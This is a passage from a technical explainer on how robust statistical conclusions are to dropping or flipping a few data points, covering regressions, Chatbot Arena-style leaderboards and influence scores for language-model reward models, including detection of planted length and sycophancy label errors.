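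On the Boston data, the two bounds were within a factor of two for 116 of the 156 ordered pairs of variables tested. Some conclusions failed after the removal of fewer than ten tracts, while others provably held after the removal of more than half. In a regression on zoning that controlled for house size and highway access, both searches found that removing about 8% of the tracts was enough to cancel the effect, and the lower bound proved that at least 22.4 tracts, or 4.4%, had to be removed.

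The number of regions limits the method. It grows roughly as n^d for n data points and d explanatory variables. With 1,000 points, two variables mean about a million regions and ten variables mean about 10^30. Moitra and Rohatgi prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that the exponent in any exact algorithm's running time must grow at least in proportion to d, so faster code won't remove the problem. They had to leave most of the Boston dataset's 13 explanatory variables out of each regression. Freund and Hopkins avoid this growth in special cases, with algorithms whose running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data. One handles a single yes-or-no treatment, and another handles difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time.

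*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) presents ACRE, an algorithm that handles more variables. It starts from the linear estimate and bounds that estimate's error, which gives a guaranteed range for the worst possible change. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the data, but the range is only useful when it is narrow. Azar and colleagues tested ACRE on simulated datasets of 1,000 points. With one explanatory variable and removals of up to 5%, its upper limit was at most 1.3 times their own theoretical minimum for the worst possible change. With 200 variables, the upper limit became very loose once removals passed about 3%. ACRE also doesn't identify which points to drop, so an analyst who wants to inspect them still needs a search.

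### When clean data should withstand removals

Suppose a search succeeds and a refit confirms that a few points decide the result. Azar and colleagues ask how often this would happen if nothing were wrong with the data. They assume that the points are independent draws from one distribution, that neither the explanatory variables nor the outcome has heavy tails, and that no explanatory variable is nearly a combination of the others. The true relationship need not be a straight line. They prove that, with high probability, removing *any* k of the n points moves a given coefficient by at most

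C × (k/n) × log(en/k)

Here e is about 2.718, and C depends on the distribution but not on n or k. The table shows the bound without the factor C for three ways of setting the budget.

| Data points | Drop 10 | Drop √n | Drop 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0079 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00013 | 0.0079 | 0.056 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0000017 | 0.0010 | 0.056 |

The possible damage goes to zero if the removed share of the data does, as in the first two budgets, but it doesn't shrink if the share is fixed. Azar and colleagues confirm the fixed-share case for a correct linear model with normally distributed explanatory variables, where removing a fixed share moves the coefficient by at least a fixed amount, however large the dataset.

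The proof of robustness is consistent with the fragile regressions on clean data that Broderick and colleagues simulated. They set the budget as a share of the data, and for a fixed share the two analyses agree. The same expression appears in both. Broderick and colleagues derived it as a linear prediction, and Azar and colleagues proved that it is a lower bound on what a refit would show.

For example, suppose the one explanatory variable and the noise both follow a standard normal distribution, and the true slope is 0.03. With a million points, the standard error is 0.001, so the estimate is about thirty standard errors from zero. The lower bound on the largest shift from removing 1% of the points is about 0.039, which is enough to turn the slope negative. For 0.1%, the bound is only about 0.006. In simulations, the bound was close to the actual largest shift for small shares, so removing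 1,000 well-chosen points should leave the slope positive, but removing 10,000 should make it negative.

The theorem limits how far removals can move a coefficient, but whether that movement overturns a conclusion depends on where the coefficient started. An estimate close to zero can change sign after a few removals, even in very clean data. In any single dataset, an analyst can compute k/n but doesn't know C. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether 21 households out of 3,769 count as "few relative to n", and the analyst has to look at the households themselves.

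### Two famous fragile results

Azar and colleagues examined the 21 better-off neighbor households whose removal reverses the cash transfers' effect in period 9. Average consumption among all the better-off neighbors that period was 226 pesos, with a standard deviation of 273. The 21 households averaged 2,670 pesos, and the highest value was 5,801, about 20 standard deviations above the overall mean. The other five combinations of period and household type had similar extremes. Azar and colleagues conclude that heavy tails caused the fragility.

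That is probably only part of the explanation. The effect on the neighbors was also weak, at about 2.3 standard errors. By the formula of Broderick and colleagues, a result with the same signal-to-noise ratio and normally distributed influence scores would change sign after losing roughly 1.5% of the sample, or some 55 households. So heavy tails could account for the difference between 55 and 21, but the result would have been fragile even without them.

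The second dataset comes from Martinez (2022), who compared countries' official economic growth with their brightness at night in satellite data and concluded that autocracies overstate their growth by about 35%. It has 3,895 observations, one per country and year. Using the sorted-score test, Martinez found 136 observations whose removal reversed his result. Rubinstein and Hopkins needed only 110 with a greedy search. Those 110 come disproportionately from a few countries and from the first and last years of the period. Observations from the same country tend to move together, so the dataset contains less information than 3,895 independent observations would, and removing the 110 is closer to removing a few countries' records than to removing 110 separate pieces of evidence.

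Azar and colleagues then refitted both datasets with the Huber loss, which treats small residuals like least squares but grows only linearly beyond a threshold τ:

loss(e) = e²/2 if |e| ≤ τ, and τ(|e| − τ/2) otherwise

The slope of this loss never exceeds τ, so a household with a very large residual has no more influence on the fit than one just past the threshold. With this loss, the greedy search had to remove far more data to reverse most of the results.

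| Result | Estimate, least squares | Estimate, Huber | Removals, least squares | Removals, Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor households, period 8 | 16.5 | 14.2 | 224 | 570 |
| Poor households, period 9 | 28.7 | 22.1 | 314 | 817 |
| Poor households, period 10 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 555 | 1,145 |
| Neighbors, period 8 | −5.5 | −0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neighbors, period 9 | 23.2 | 11.2 | 21 | 124 |
| Neighbors, period 10 | 21.1 | 13.4 | 26 | 162 |
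| Growth in autocracies | 0.021 | 0.018 | 110 | 170 |

The exception, neighbors in period 8, was never statistically significant. All the removal counts are upper bounds.

Broderick and colleagues expected that a better estimator would rarely remove fragility. The cash transfer data are a counterexample, because least squares is noisy when an outcome has such heavy tails. But the Huber estimate also measures a somewhat different quantity. It gives less weight to the households that consume the most, and it halved the estimated effect for the neighbors in period 9. Azar and colleagues set the threshold τ to 1. If they measured residuals in pesos, nearly every household's residual exceeded it, and the fit was close to a median regression. A policymaker who wants to know how much total consumption rose needs the mean, and the least-squares estimate of the mean still depends on 21 households.

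The Huber loss does not protect against leverage either. In the simulation with a point at x = y = 1,000,000, a line with slope −1 would leave that point with a residual of two million and, with τ = 1, a loss of about the same size. A line through the point would give the other thousand points a total loss of little more than a thousand, so the Huber fit would also go through it.

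## How do drop and flip tests work on pairwise preferences?

On a site such as Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard ranks the models by their Bradley–Terry scores. Fitting those scores is a form of regression, so a drop test works here much as it does on a microcredit trial, with the gap between two models' scores as φ.

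To see the regression, give each vote a row x with one entry per model: 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for all the others. If θ is the list of scores, then xᵀθ is the winner's score minus the loser's, and

p = σ(xᵀθ)

is the probability that the fitted model gives to the result the voter actually chose. The fit picks the θ that minimizes the sum of −log p over all the votes. This is logistic regression, the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes. Only the gaps between scores matter, so analysts fix one model's score at zero.

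### One gradient gives both effects

The gradient of −log p with respect to the scores is −(1 − p)x, and the Hessian is

H = Σ p_m(1 − p_m) x_m x_mᵀ

where the sum runs over all the votes. The general influence formula, −H⁻¹ times the gradient, then gives (1 − p)H⁻¹x for raising a vote's weight. Dropping the vote does the reverse:

effect of a drop ≈ −(1 − p) H⁻¹x

A flip drops the original vote and adds one with the opposite result. The new vote has row −x and probability 1 − p, so adding it moves the scores by −p H⁻¹x. The two parts add up to

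effect of a flip ≈ −(1 − p) H⁻¹x − p H⁻¹x = −H⁻¹x

Both effects point in the same direction, and the flip goes 1/(1 − p) times as far.

| Fitted probability of the recorded result | Drop | Flip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (an upset) | 0.9 units | 1 unit | 1.1 |
| 0.5 (an even contest) | 0.5 units | 1 unit | 2 |
| 0.9 (the expected result) | 0.1 units | 1 unit | 10 |

In a drop test, the most useful votes to remove are therefore upsets. To push a model down, these are its wins against stronger opponents, and to push it up, its losses to weaker ones. This doesn't apply to a flip test, because its formula no longer contains p. The votes selected for flipping depend only on which models were compared, which one won, and how much other evidence there is about the two.

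How easily a model's score moves depends on the Hessian, H. Each vote adds p(1 − p) to H along its own row, which is at most 0.25 and close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain. A model with many close contests therefore has a score that is hard to move. H doesn't depend on the labels, so flipping a vote leaves it unchanged at the current scores, and the one-step Newton correction affects drops but not flips.

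### Two models and a thousand votes

Suppose model A beat model B in 510 of 1,000 votes. With only two models, the fitted gap is simply log(510/490), or about 0.0400, so we can compare the estimates with exact answers.

Dropping 20 of A's wins ties A and B at 490 wins each, and dropping one more puts B ahead. Flipping 10 of A's wins instead ties them at 500 each, and flipping one more puts B ahead.

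For the linear estimate, H is 1,000 × 0.51 × 0.49 = 249.9. Each drop moves the gap by 0.49/249.9, or 0.00196. Dividing 0.0400 by that gives 20.4, so the estimate is 21 drops, which is correct. Each flip moves the gap by 1/249.9, or 0.00400, and the same division gives 9.997, so the estimate is ten flips. The estimated gap after ten flips is −0.00001, but the true gap is exactly zero. An analyst who trusted the estimate would report a reversal that hadn't happened, a mistake that one refit corrects.

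A's lead here is only about 0.6 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. If A had won 51,000 of 100,000 votes instead, the lead would be more than six standard errors, and we would have to drop 2,001 votes or flip 1,001 to reverse it. As in the regressions, the share needed hardly changes: it is still about 2% of the votes for drops and 1% for flips.

With more than two models, a vote that doesn't involve B can still change the gap between A and B. Dropping A's loss to a third model C raises A relative to every other model, including B.

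### Searching a leaderboard

In their leaderboard study, Huang and colleagues test whether dropping a few votes can change which models are in the top k. The top k changes only if a model inside it falls behind one outside it, so with M models there are k(M − k) pairs to check. They start with the pair whose scores are closest and run the same test as for a regression, ranking every vote, including votes between other models, by its influence on the gap between the two scores. If refitting without the most influential votes doesn't change the pair's order, they move on to the next closest pair.

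Checking both the top one and the top five on about 50,000 votes took under three minutes in total on a laptop. Across nine datasets, the search proposed nine sets of votes that would change the leader, and refitting confirmed all nine.

However, the paper's printed formula for the influence scores multiplies (1 − p)H⁻¹x by an extra factor of p(1 − p). This factor doesn't appear in the gradient, and the example with two models shows that it is wrong. Dropping one of A's 510 wins lowers the gap by log(510/509), or 0.00196. The formula without the extra factor also gives 0.00196, while the printed one gives 0.00049, a quarter of the true effect. The factor would be correct if the residual in the formula had already been divided by p(1 − p), so this may be a transcription error.

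If the code had the same error, the extra factor would lower the scores of upsets, and the search would favor even contests (0.125 units at p = 0.5, against 0.081 at p = 0.1). But in the final version of the paper, the two votes that changed the leader of Chatbot Arena were upsets, which suggests that the code used the right formula. Even a wrong score could only make the search less efficient, because the refit doesn't use the scores.

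### Two votes out of 57,477

In the version of the study presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, dropping two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena. Dropping one vote was enough to change which models were in the top ten or the top twenty, while changing the top three required dropping 29.

MT-Bench uses carefully written questions, and its judges are mostly graduate students. Its top ranking was much harder to overturn. Changing the leader took 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%), compared with 18 of 10,501 (0.17%) in WebDev Arena, where models build web pages.

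The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both versions of GPT-4, GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview. The two dropped votes were losses by the 0125 version to far weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7b. The paper names the 0125 version as the original leader in one place and the 1106 version in another. The 1106 version must have been the original leader, because removing the 0125 version's losses raises its score, which could not change the leader if the 0125 version were already first.

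One of the two prompts asked how to write a Python package that others could install, and the other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Huang and colleagues gave both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which judged the GPT-4 answer clearly better each time, so the two votes may well have been mistakes. But the Bradley–Terry model doesn't use the text of the answers, so any other GPT-4 loss to Vicuna-13b would have had the same influence score, even if the vote was justified. The search finds upsets because the formula gives them high scores, and some upsets are fair, since a model that should lose one contest in ten will deserve some of those losses.

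### How close the leaders were

The share of 0.003% also makes the leaderboard look more fragile than it is. In the slides for the same study, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. For Chatbot Arena, 1% is about 575 votes. The dataset covers 64 models, so the average model took part in only about 1,800 votes, and 575 would be about a third of them. Most of the other votes compare models far from the top and carry little information about which model is first.

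Two votes are about 0.1% of 1,800. MT-Bench has fewer models, and one of them takes part in 30% of its comparisons, or about 1,000, so the same calculation gives roughly 9% there. The difference between the two leaderboards is still very large and needs an explanation.

The simpler explanation is that MT-Bench had a clearer leader, though Huang and colleagues point to its expert judges and better questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 won 63% of its contests with the second-placed model on MT-Bench, while the leader on Chatbot Arena won 55%. To test how much the margin matters, the team removed every vote involving the second-placed model on Chatbot Arena. Changing the leader then took 38 drops instead of two. With the second to fifth models removed, it took 63 drops. Expert judges may well help produce clear margins, but the two datasets also compare different models, so comparing them can't separate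 the effect of the judges from that of the models.

Random removal is another way to measure the margin. When the team dropped a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the top model stayed the same in 77% of 100 trials. When they dropped 0.1%, it stayed the same in 97%.

Dropping a random share α of a dataset typically shifts an estimate by about √(α/(1 − α)) standard errors, which is 0.10 when α is 1%. For such shifts to change the leader 23% of the time, the gap between the top two must be only about 0.07 standard errors. The trials at 0.1% imply a similar gap of about 0.06. A two-sided significance test at the 5% level would require a gap of 1.96 standard errors.

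The votes therefore gave little evidence about which of the two GPT-4 versions should rank higher, and a standard error would have shown this without any search. A rough calculation with the influence formula supports this. For a model with 1,800 votes and an average p(1 − p) of 0.2, dropping one upset with p = 0.1 moves the score by about 0.9/360, or 0.0025. Two such drops close a gap of 0.005. With a gap that size, the leader would win 50.1% of contests against the runner-up.

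Removing 575 random votes takes out wins and losses alike, and their effects mostly cancel, while the two chosen votes both shift the result in the same direction. A team that checked its leaderboard only by leaving out random votes would therefore find it fairly stable.

The bootstrap, the usual tool for this kind of check, repeatedly draws a random dataset of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and refits the scores each time. It measures how much the scores would vary with a fresh sample of similar votes. When Huang and colleagues computed Chatbot Arena rankings with the bootstrap, they had to drop 29 votes instead of two to change the top model, which is still only 0.05% of the data. Resampling doesn't protect a ranking against the removal of particular votes, because those votes also appear in most of the resampled datasets.

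### Flips, additions and confidence intervals

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extend the test to flipped and added votes. They score every possible change with the gradient formula above, without the extra factor, then make the highest-scoring changes and refit. The table shows the number of changes they needed to replace the leader, next to the number of drops Huang and colleagues needed on the same datasets. One of the datasets is for ranking basketball teams and another is for ranking tennis players.

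| Dataset | Comparisons | Drops (Huang and colleagues) | Drops (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Flips (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
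| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Flips always needed fewer changes than drops. The ratio of drops to flips (the last two columns) is exactly two for MT-Bench, Vision Arena and tennis, as the formula predicts for even contests. It is below two for basketball and the two Chatbot Arena datasets, as we would expect if the drop search found upsets. In WebDev Arena it is about 15. If the two searches chose similar votes there, the average p would be about 0.93, which would mean the drop search mostly removed wins to which the model already gave a high probability.

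Tests that add votes come in several versions. In the most restricted, the analyst chooses which two models to compare, and the higher-rated model always wins. In the least restricted, the analyst also chooses the winner. Adding nine votes was enough to change the leader on Chatbot Arena in both versions. On MT-Bench, Vision Arena and WebDev Arena, adding votes equal to as much as 5% of the dataset did not change the leader in any version, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues call these leaderboards robust to additions.

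That label is doubtful. Flipping a vote means dropping it and adding one with the opposite result, and in an even contest each step contributes half of the effect. If 25 flips replace the leader of Vision Arena, about 50 added votes with the same reversed results should too, and the budget allowed almost 1,500. The search probably failed because its list of candidates seems to contain each pairing or result only once, so the useful ones run out.

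Because the top models in a ranking may be nearly tied, the paper also uses a stricter test than a change of order. After the refit, the 95% confidence interval of the model that moved up must lie entirely above that of the model it replaced.

| Dataset | Places tested | Drops to swap | Drops to separate | Flips to swap | Flips to separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 22 and 23 | 2 | 19 | 1 | 12 |
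| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 31 and 32 | 1 | 31 | 1 | 17 |
| Vision Arena | 14 and 15 | 4 | 43 | 3 | 33 |
| WebDev Arena | 12 and 13 | 3 | 342 | 2 | 23 |
| MT-Bench | 2 and 3 | 13 | 62 | 7 | 33 |
| NBA basketball | 8 and 9 | 2 | 46 | 1 | 25 |
| ATP tennis | 8 and 9 | 1 | more than 5% of the data | 1 | 7 |

On average, separating two models' intervals took 13 times as many changes as swapping their ranks. Even so, dropping just 19 preferences can make a model look significantly better than one that had been ranked above it.

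The paper tested the neighboring models that were already closest to a separated reversal, so these figures describe a weak spot in each leaderboard and provide little information about first place. The intervals also assume that nobody selected the votes. Targeted removal violates that assumption, so the intervals serve here only as a measure of the distance between scores and no longer have a 95% chance of containing the true value. The paper also enters each vote into the regression as two rows, one from each model's side. This doesn't change the scores, but if the interval formula counts the rows as separate evidence, the intervals are too narrow by a factor of √2 and separate too easily.

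The overall order of a leaderboard is much more stable than the places of individual models. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. After 30 flips chosen to disrupt the Chatbot Arena ranking most, τ was about 0.985, which means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among its 64 models changed order. Thirty drops changed the order of about six pairs. Removing all the votes for one well-connected model had a larger effect, but it also removed 6.2% of the data. In that test, 28 other models changed rank and one moved ten places.

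### Why the two studies report different counts

The two papers agree exactly on three datasets and disagree on the other four, by a factor of ten for WebDev Arena. Ties may explain part of the disagreement. Oyarhoseini and colleagues count a tie as one win for each side. The September 2025 version of the study by Huang and colleagues excluded ties, which left 39,716 votes on Chatbot Arena, and changing the leader required dropping nine of them. The final version uses all 57,477 votes, and dropping two was enough to change the leader.

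The choice of how to handle ties seems to have decided which model ranked first. In the earlier version, the nine dropped votes were wins by GPT-4-0125-preview over GPT-4-1106-preview, so 0125-preview must have been leading. In the final version, the two dropped votes were losses for 0125-preview, so it was behind.

Ties can't explain every difference, because NBA games don't end in ties and the NBA counts still differ, at 17 and 24. The data may also have been prepared differently, or the votes ranked by different scores, since Oyarhoseini and colleagues apply the one-step Newton correction. But that correction is tiny for a vote with low leverage, so it is unlikely to turn 18 drops into 179. A difference in the fitted WebDev scores, perhaps from how ties were handled, seems more plausible, but checking this would require running both programs on the same table of votes.

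All of these counts are upper bounds on the size of the smallest set that would change the result, so the ranking is at least this fragile and may be more so. Huang and colleagues make the same point in the abstract of a 2026 keynote on the work, where they describe the refit as a lower bound on sensitivity. Both searches sort the votes by scores from a single fit, so they can miss a smaller set because of masking. Neither study uses the greedy removal that did best on the regressions.

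The table's count of three flips, from the search by Oyarhoseini and colleagues, is probably too high. Dropping two of GPT-4-0125-preview's losses put it on top. Turning those losses into wins would raise it further, because in a Bradley–Terry model an extra win never lowers the winner relative to any other model. If both papers had fitted the same scores, two flips would therefore have been enough to change the leader.

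### One score per model, or a score for any text

A leaderboard with 64 models has 63 free scores and, on Chatbot Arena, about 900 votes per score. Its loss is convex, so it has no misleading local minima, and there is exactly one best fit as long as wins and losses link all the models. Refitting is quick and always gives the same answer for the same votes, so any change in the ranking must come from the dropped votes.

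A reward model scores text using millions or billions of shared parameters, whereas a leaderboard has one score for each model, such as GPT-4 or Vicuna. A leaderboard vote about Python packaging is interchangeable with one about poetry if the same two models took part and the same one won. The text of a pair matters in a reward model because it determines which other scores the pair will affect. Removing a comparison of two running plans might change the scores of other fitness advice and barely affect answers about contract law, or it might change nothing because a hundred similar pairs remain.

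The ratio between flips and drops does carry over, at least in the first-order estimate, because reward models use the same loss. It could become very large for a reward model that fits its training data closely. For a pair with p = 0.99, the estimated effect of a flip is 100 times that of a drop.

The vote counts from the leaderboard studies don't carry over to reward models. Two votes changed the leader of Chatbot Arena because the conclusion was about two models that were practically tied. A reward model's held-out accuracy depends on thousands of score gaps, and a small change in the parameters affects it only where a gap is already close to zero. Accuracy could therefore be much harder to overturn than first place on a leaderboard. A comparison of two reward models with almost equal accuracy could be just as fragile as the leaderboard result. Neither leaderboard study trained a reward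 model, so neither tested these possibilities.

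## How are influence scores computed for a neural reward model?

The simplest kind of reward model uses almost the same regression as the leaderboard, but each pair's row describes the two responses instead of naming two models.

The description comes from a language model. When a language model reads a text, it computes a long list of numbers called the final hidden state, which it normally uses to predict the next word. Write h(x, y) for this list. The added layer that turns it into a score is often a small linear head, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains:

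r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Suppose the developer freezes the language model and trains only w and b. Each pair then has a fixed difference vector, d = h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected). Because b cancels, the score gap is w · d and the loss is −log σ(w · d). This is a logistic regression, so the leaderboard formulas apply with d in place of x. Dropping the pair changes w by about −(1 − p) H⁻¹d, and flipping it changes w by about −H⁻¹d.

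If the conclusion is that response A scores higher than response B, and their difference vector is c, then φ = w · c. Dropping a pair changes φ by about −(1 − p) cᵀH⁻¹d. The change is large when the two responses in the pair differ in the same way as A and B, and few other pairs do.

An invented example shows how much the second condition matters. In 990 of 1,000 pairs, the responses differ only in length, and the longer one won 693 times. In the other ten, the responses differ only in accuracy, and the more accurate one won seven times. Both win rates are 70%, so the head gives both features the same weight, log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Reversing the preference for longer responses takes 199 flips, while reversing the preference for more accurate ones takes three, or 0.3% of the data.

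*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,048 features per text. With a linear head, H would then have about four million entries, and a laptop could invert it in seconds. If there are fewer pairs than features, the head can usually fit every label, and the loss keeps falling as w grows, so no w minimizes it. The developer then has to penalize large weights, and a penalty of λ|w|²/2 adds λ to each diagonal entry of H.

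Frozen features also make refits fast. Sun and colleagues trained and evaluated a small three-layer network on 10,000 examples in 28 seconds on a CPU, while fine-tuning a Gemma language model with 2 billion parameters took 79 minutes on a GPU. At 28 seconds per refit, greedy removal of 100 pairs using influence scores would take under an hour. However, they used only the small network and boosted decision trees, and left linear heads for future work. The influence formula doesn't apply to the trees because their splits don't change smoothly with the data.

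Freezing the language model leaves out any effect the pairs would have on how it represents text. If h doesn't distinguish a sound medical answer from a confident wrong one, no choice of w can separate them. In tests on HH-RLHF prompts, with labels from another reward model, frozen features matched fine-tuning on harmlessness. They also did at least as well when labels were few or very noisy. On helpfulness, the fine-tuned Gemma model did better and gained more from additional and cleaner labels. In *OR Else* (2026), a small non-linear head on a frozen Llama model ordered only 60–61% of its training pairs correctly, although noisy labels or the cut-off at 512 tokens may also have contributed to the low accuracy.

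A drop test on a frozen model can therefore miss pairs that would matter in a fine-tuned one because they change the features.

### Influence on validation loss

Many developers train the language model together with the head, as *CRISP* (2026) does for reward models that judge whether answers are culturally appropriate. The gradient of a pair's loss is then

−(1 − p) × ( ∇r(x, chosen) − ∇r(x, rejected) )

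where ∇r lists how the score changes with each trained parameter. For a linear head on frozen features, ∇r with respect to w is just h, and the bracket is d. With fine-tuning, the bracket has an entry for every trained weight in the network, and it changes during training.

Min and colleagues measure how much each pair affects the loss on a held-out validation set:

I_val = −(gradient of validation loss)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the pair's loss)

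This is the influence formula from the regressions, applied to the validation loss, except that H is the average Hessian over the n training pairs instead of the total. A positive value means the pair is harmful, because giving it more weight raises the validation loss.

Removing a pair takes away 1/n of the total weight, so the predicted change in validation loss is −I_val/n. *CUPID* (2025) uses the same conversion to choose training data for robots. Min and colleagues sum the validation losses instead of averaging them, so predicting the change in the average loss also requires dividing by the size of the validation set. Neither division affects the ranking of the pairs. But with 15,000 training pairs and 2,629 validation pairs, as in one of their experiments, leaving out both would make the predicted change about 39 million times too large.

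### Working around the Hessian

Llama-3-8B, the model that Min and colleagues fine-tuned, has 8 billion parameters, so its full Hessian would have about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. The inverse may not exist either. One pair contributes

p(1 − p) ∇gap ∇gapᵀ − (1 − p) ∇²gap

to the Hessian, where "gap" is the difference between its two scores. With 15,000 pairs, the first terms add curvature in at most 15,000 directions and leave the rest flat. The second term, which is zero for a linear head, can make the loss curve downwards.

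Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to each of the chosen weight matrices, and trains only the thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but its rank-16 adapter has only 131,072. Min and colleagues trained 42 million parameters this way. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained about 1.2 million in a smaller Llama model. If training changed only the adapters, computing influence only for them loses nothing. For a fully fine-tuned model, such as those in *CRISP*, this shortcut would ignore most of what training changed. Even with 42 million parameters, the Hessian would take about 7 petabytes to store.

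Damping handles the flat directions by adding a small constant λ to the diagonal of H. A direction with curvature c then contributes in proportion to 1/(c + λ) instead of 1/c. With λ = 0.01, the value Fein and Aranguiz-Dias chose, a direction with curvature 1 contributes about 1% less, while one with curvature 0.0001 contributes about a hundredth as much. So λ partly determines the size of the estimated effects.

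**Conjugate gradients.** The analyst doesn't need the whole inverse, only x = (H + λI)⁻¹v, where v is the validation gradient. This is the x that minimizes

½ xᵀ(H + λI)x − vᵀx

The conjugate gradient method starts at x = 0 and improves x in steps, choosing each direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. Each step multiplies H by one vector. Software can compute this product without storing H by differentiating the gradient along that vector. A pair's influence is minus the dot product of its gradient with the final x.

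Fein and Aranguiz-Dias ran this search for each of 100 validation pairs and averaged the scores. At each step, they estimated the product with H from a new random batch of 20 training pairs, although the method assumes that H stays the same throughout. Damping of 0.01 guarantees a unique minimum only if no direction curves downwards by 0.01 or more.

**DataInf.** Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, replace the search with a formula, in four steps:

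1. Replace H with the average of g_i g_iᵀ, where g_i is the gradient of training example i. The two are equal in expectation if the labels follow the model's own probabilities.
2. Treat each layer of the network separately.
3. Add damping in each layer.
4. Invert g_i g_iᵀ + λI for each example and average the inverses, instead of inverting the average.

The inverse in step 4 has a simple formula, which leaves only dot products to compute:

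influence of example k = Σ over layers (1/λ) × [ average over i of (v·g_i)(g_i·g_k)/(λ + g_i·g_i) − v·g_k ]

Steps 1 and 4 can both distort the size of the scores. Step 1 greatly understates the curvature if a reward model fits its training data closely. For a preference pair with p = 0.99, it uses (1 − p)² = 0.0001 instead of the p(1 − p) = 0.0099 in the first term of the Hessian.

Step 4 can be illustrated with a single parameter, two examples with gradients 1 and 3, and λ = 1. The average squared gradient is 5, and adding λ gives 6, so the correct inverse is 1/6, or about 0.17. DataInf adds λ to each squared gradient, inverts each sum, and averages the results, 1/2 and 1/10, to get 0.30. This makes every score 80% too large but doesn't change the ranking.

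Kwon and colleagues compared DataInf with the exact inverse of the matrix from step 3 on RoBERTa, a language model small enough for the exact inverse to be computed. On one dataset, with rank-1 adapters, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact scores. Plain dot products of gradients reached 0.50, and an older iterative method called LiSSA reached 0.45. The correlation generally fell as the adapters grew. On another dataset, computing 4,500 scores took 13 seconds with DataInf and more than three hours with the exact inverse. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses an alternative, EK-FAC, on fine-tuned language models. EK-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer by combining two much smaller matrices.

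**Compression.** One gradient of Min and colleagues' reward model takes up 160 MB, so storing the gradients of 100,000 pairs would take 15.6 terabytes. They compress each gradient to 256 KB with a method called OPORP. It shuffles the 42 million entries, multiplies each by a random +1 or −1, and adds them up in 65,536 bins of about 640 entries. All gradients share the same shuffle and the same signs. For a bin with two entries, the product of two compressed gradients is

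(s₁a₁ + s₂a₂)(s₁b₁ + s₂b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + s₁s₂(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)

The first two terms are the dot product. The last term is an error that is equally likely to be added or subtracted, so these errors tend to cancel over many bins. The resulting scores had correlations of 0.94 and 0.93 with uncompressed DataInf scores in the team's two main experiments.

For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and scoring took 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for ordinary DataInf. This approach would suit an analyst who wants to test several conclusions about one reward model, since for each new conclusion they only have to compute its gradient and score the pairs again.

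*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) computes influence scores by sampling, without using the Hessian. The method starts from a trained reward model with 9 billion parameters, randomly samples parameter values near the trained ones while keeping the training loss low, and records each pair's loss and the validation loss for each sample. If the validation loss tends to be low whenever a pair's loss is low, more weight on that pair should lower the validation loss. The influence score is therefore proportional to minus the covariance of the two losses. Near a simple bowl-shaped minimum, this agrees with the usual formula because the samples spread furthest in the directions where the curvature is lowest. The method also works when the Hessian has no inverse, but the scores depend on how far the analyst lets the samples spread from the trained values.

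The scores also showed a data error. Of 77,012 pairs, 2,504 had exactly the same scores because the software had cut off the text before the responses began, leaving the two sides of each pair identical.

### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues used influence scores mainly to find bad labels. They trained Llama-3-8B on 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF after planting errors in the data. To create length bias, they took a fifth of the pairs and reversed every label that favored the shorter response, which changed 6.56% of all labels. To create sycophancy bias, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how sycophantic each response was, then reversed labels that favored a slightly less sycophantic response, which changed 4.17%.

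They scored each pair by its influence on validation pairs without the bias. The validation set was either 2,629 pairs in which the shorter response had won or 171 pairs in which the less sycophantic response had won. The table compares influence with four other scores. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reversed pair scores higher than a randomly chosen untouched one, so random guessing gives 0.5. "Cleared" is the share of untouched pairs that score below a threshold that catches 80% of the reversed pairs.

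| Score | Length: AUC | Length: cleared | Sycophancy: AUC | Sycophancy: cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 66% | 0.711 | 49% |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 36% | 0.585 | 30% |
| Entropy of its prediction | 0.589 | 33% | 0.533 | 28% |
| Mahalanobis distance to validation pairs | 0.576 | 28% | 0.560 | 24% |
| Distance to nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 30% | 0.533 | 23% |

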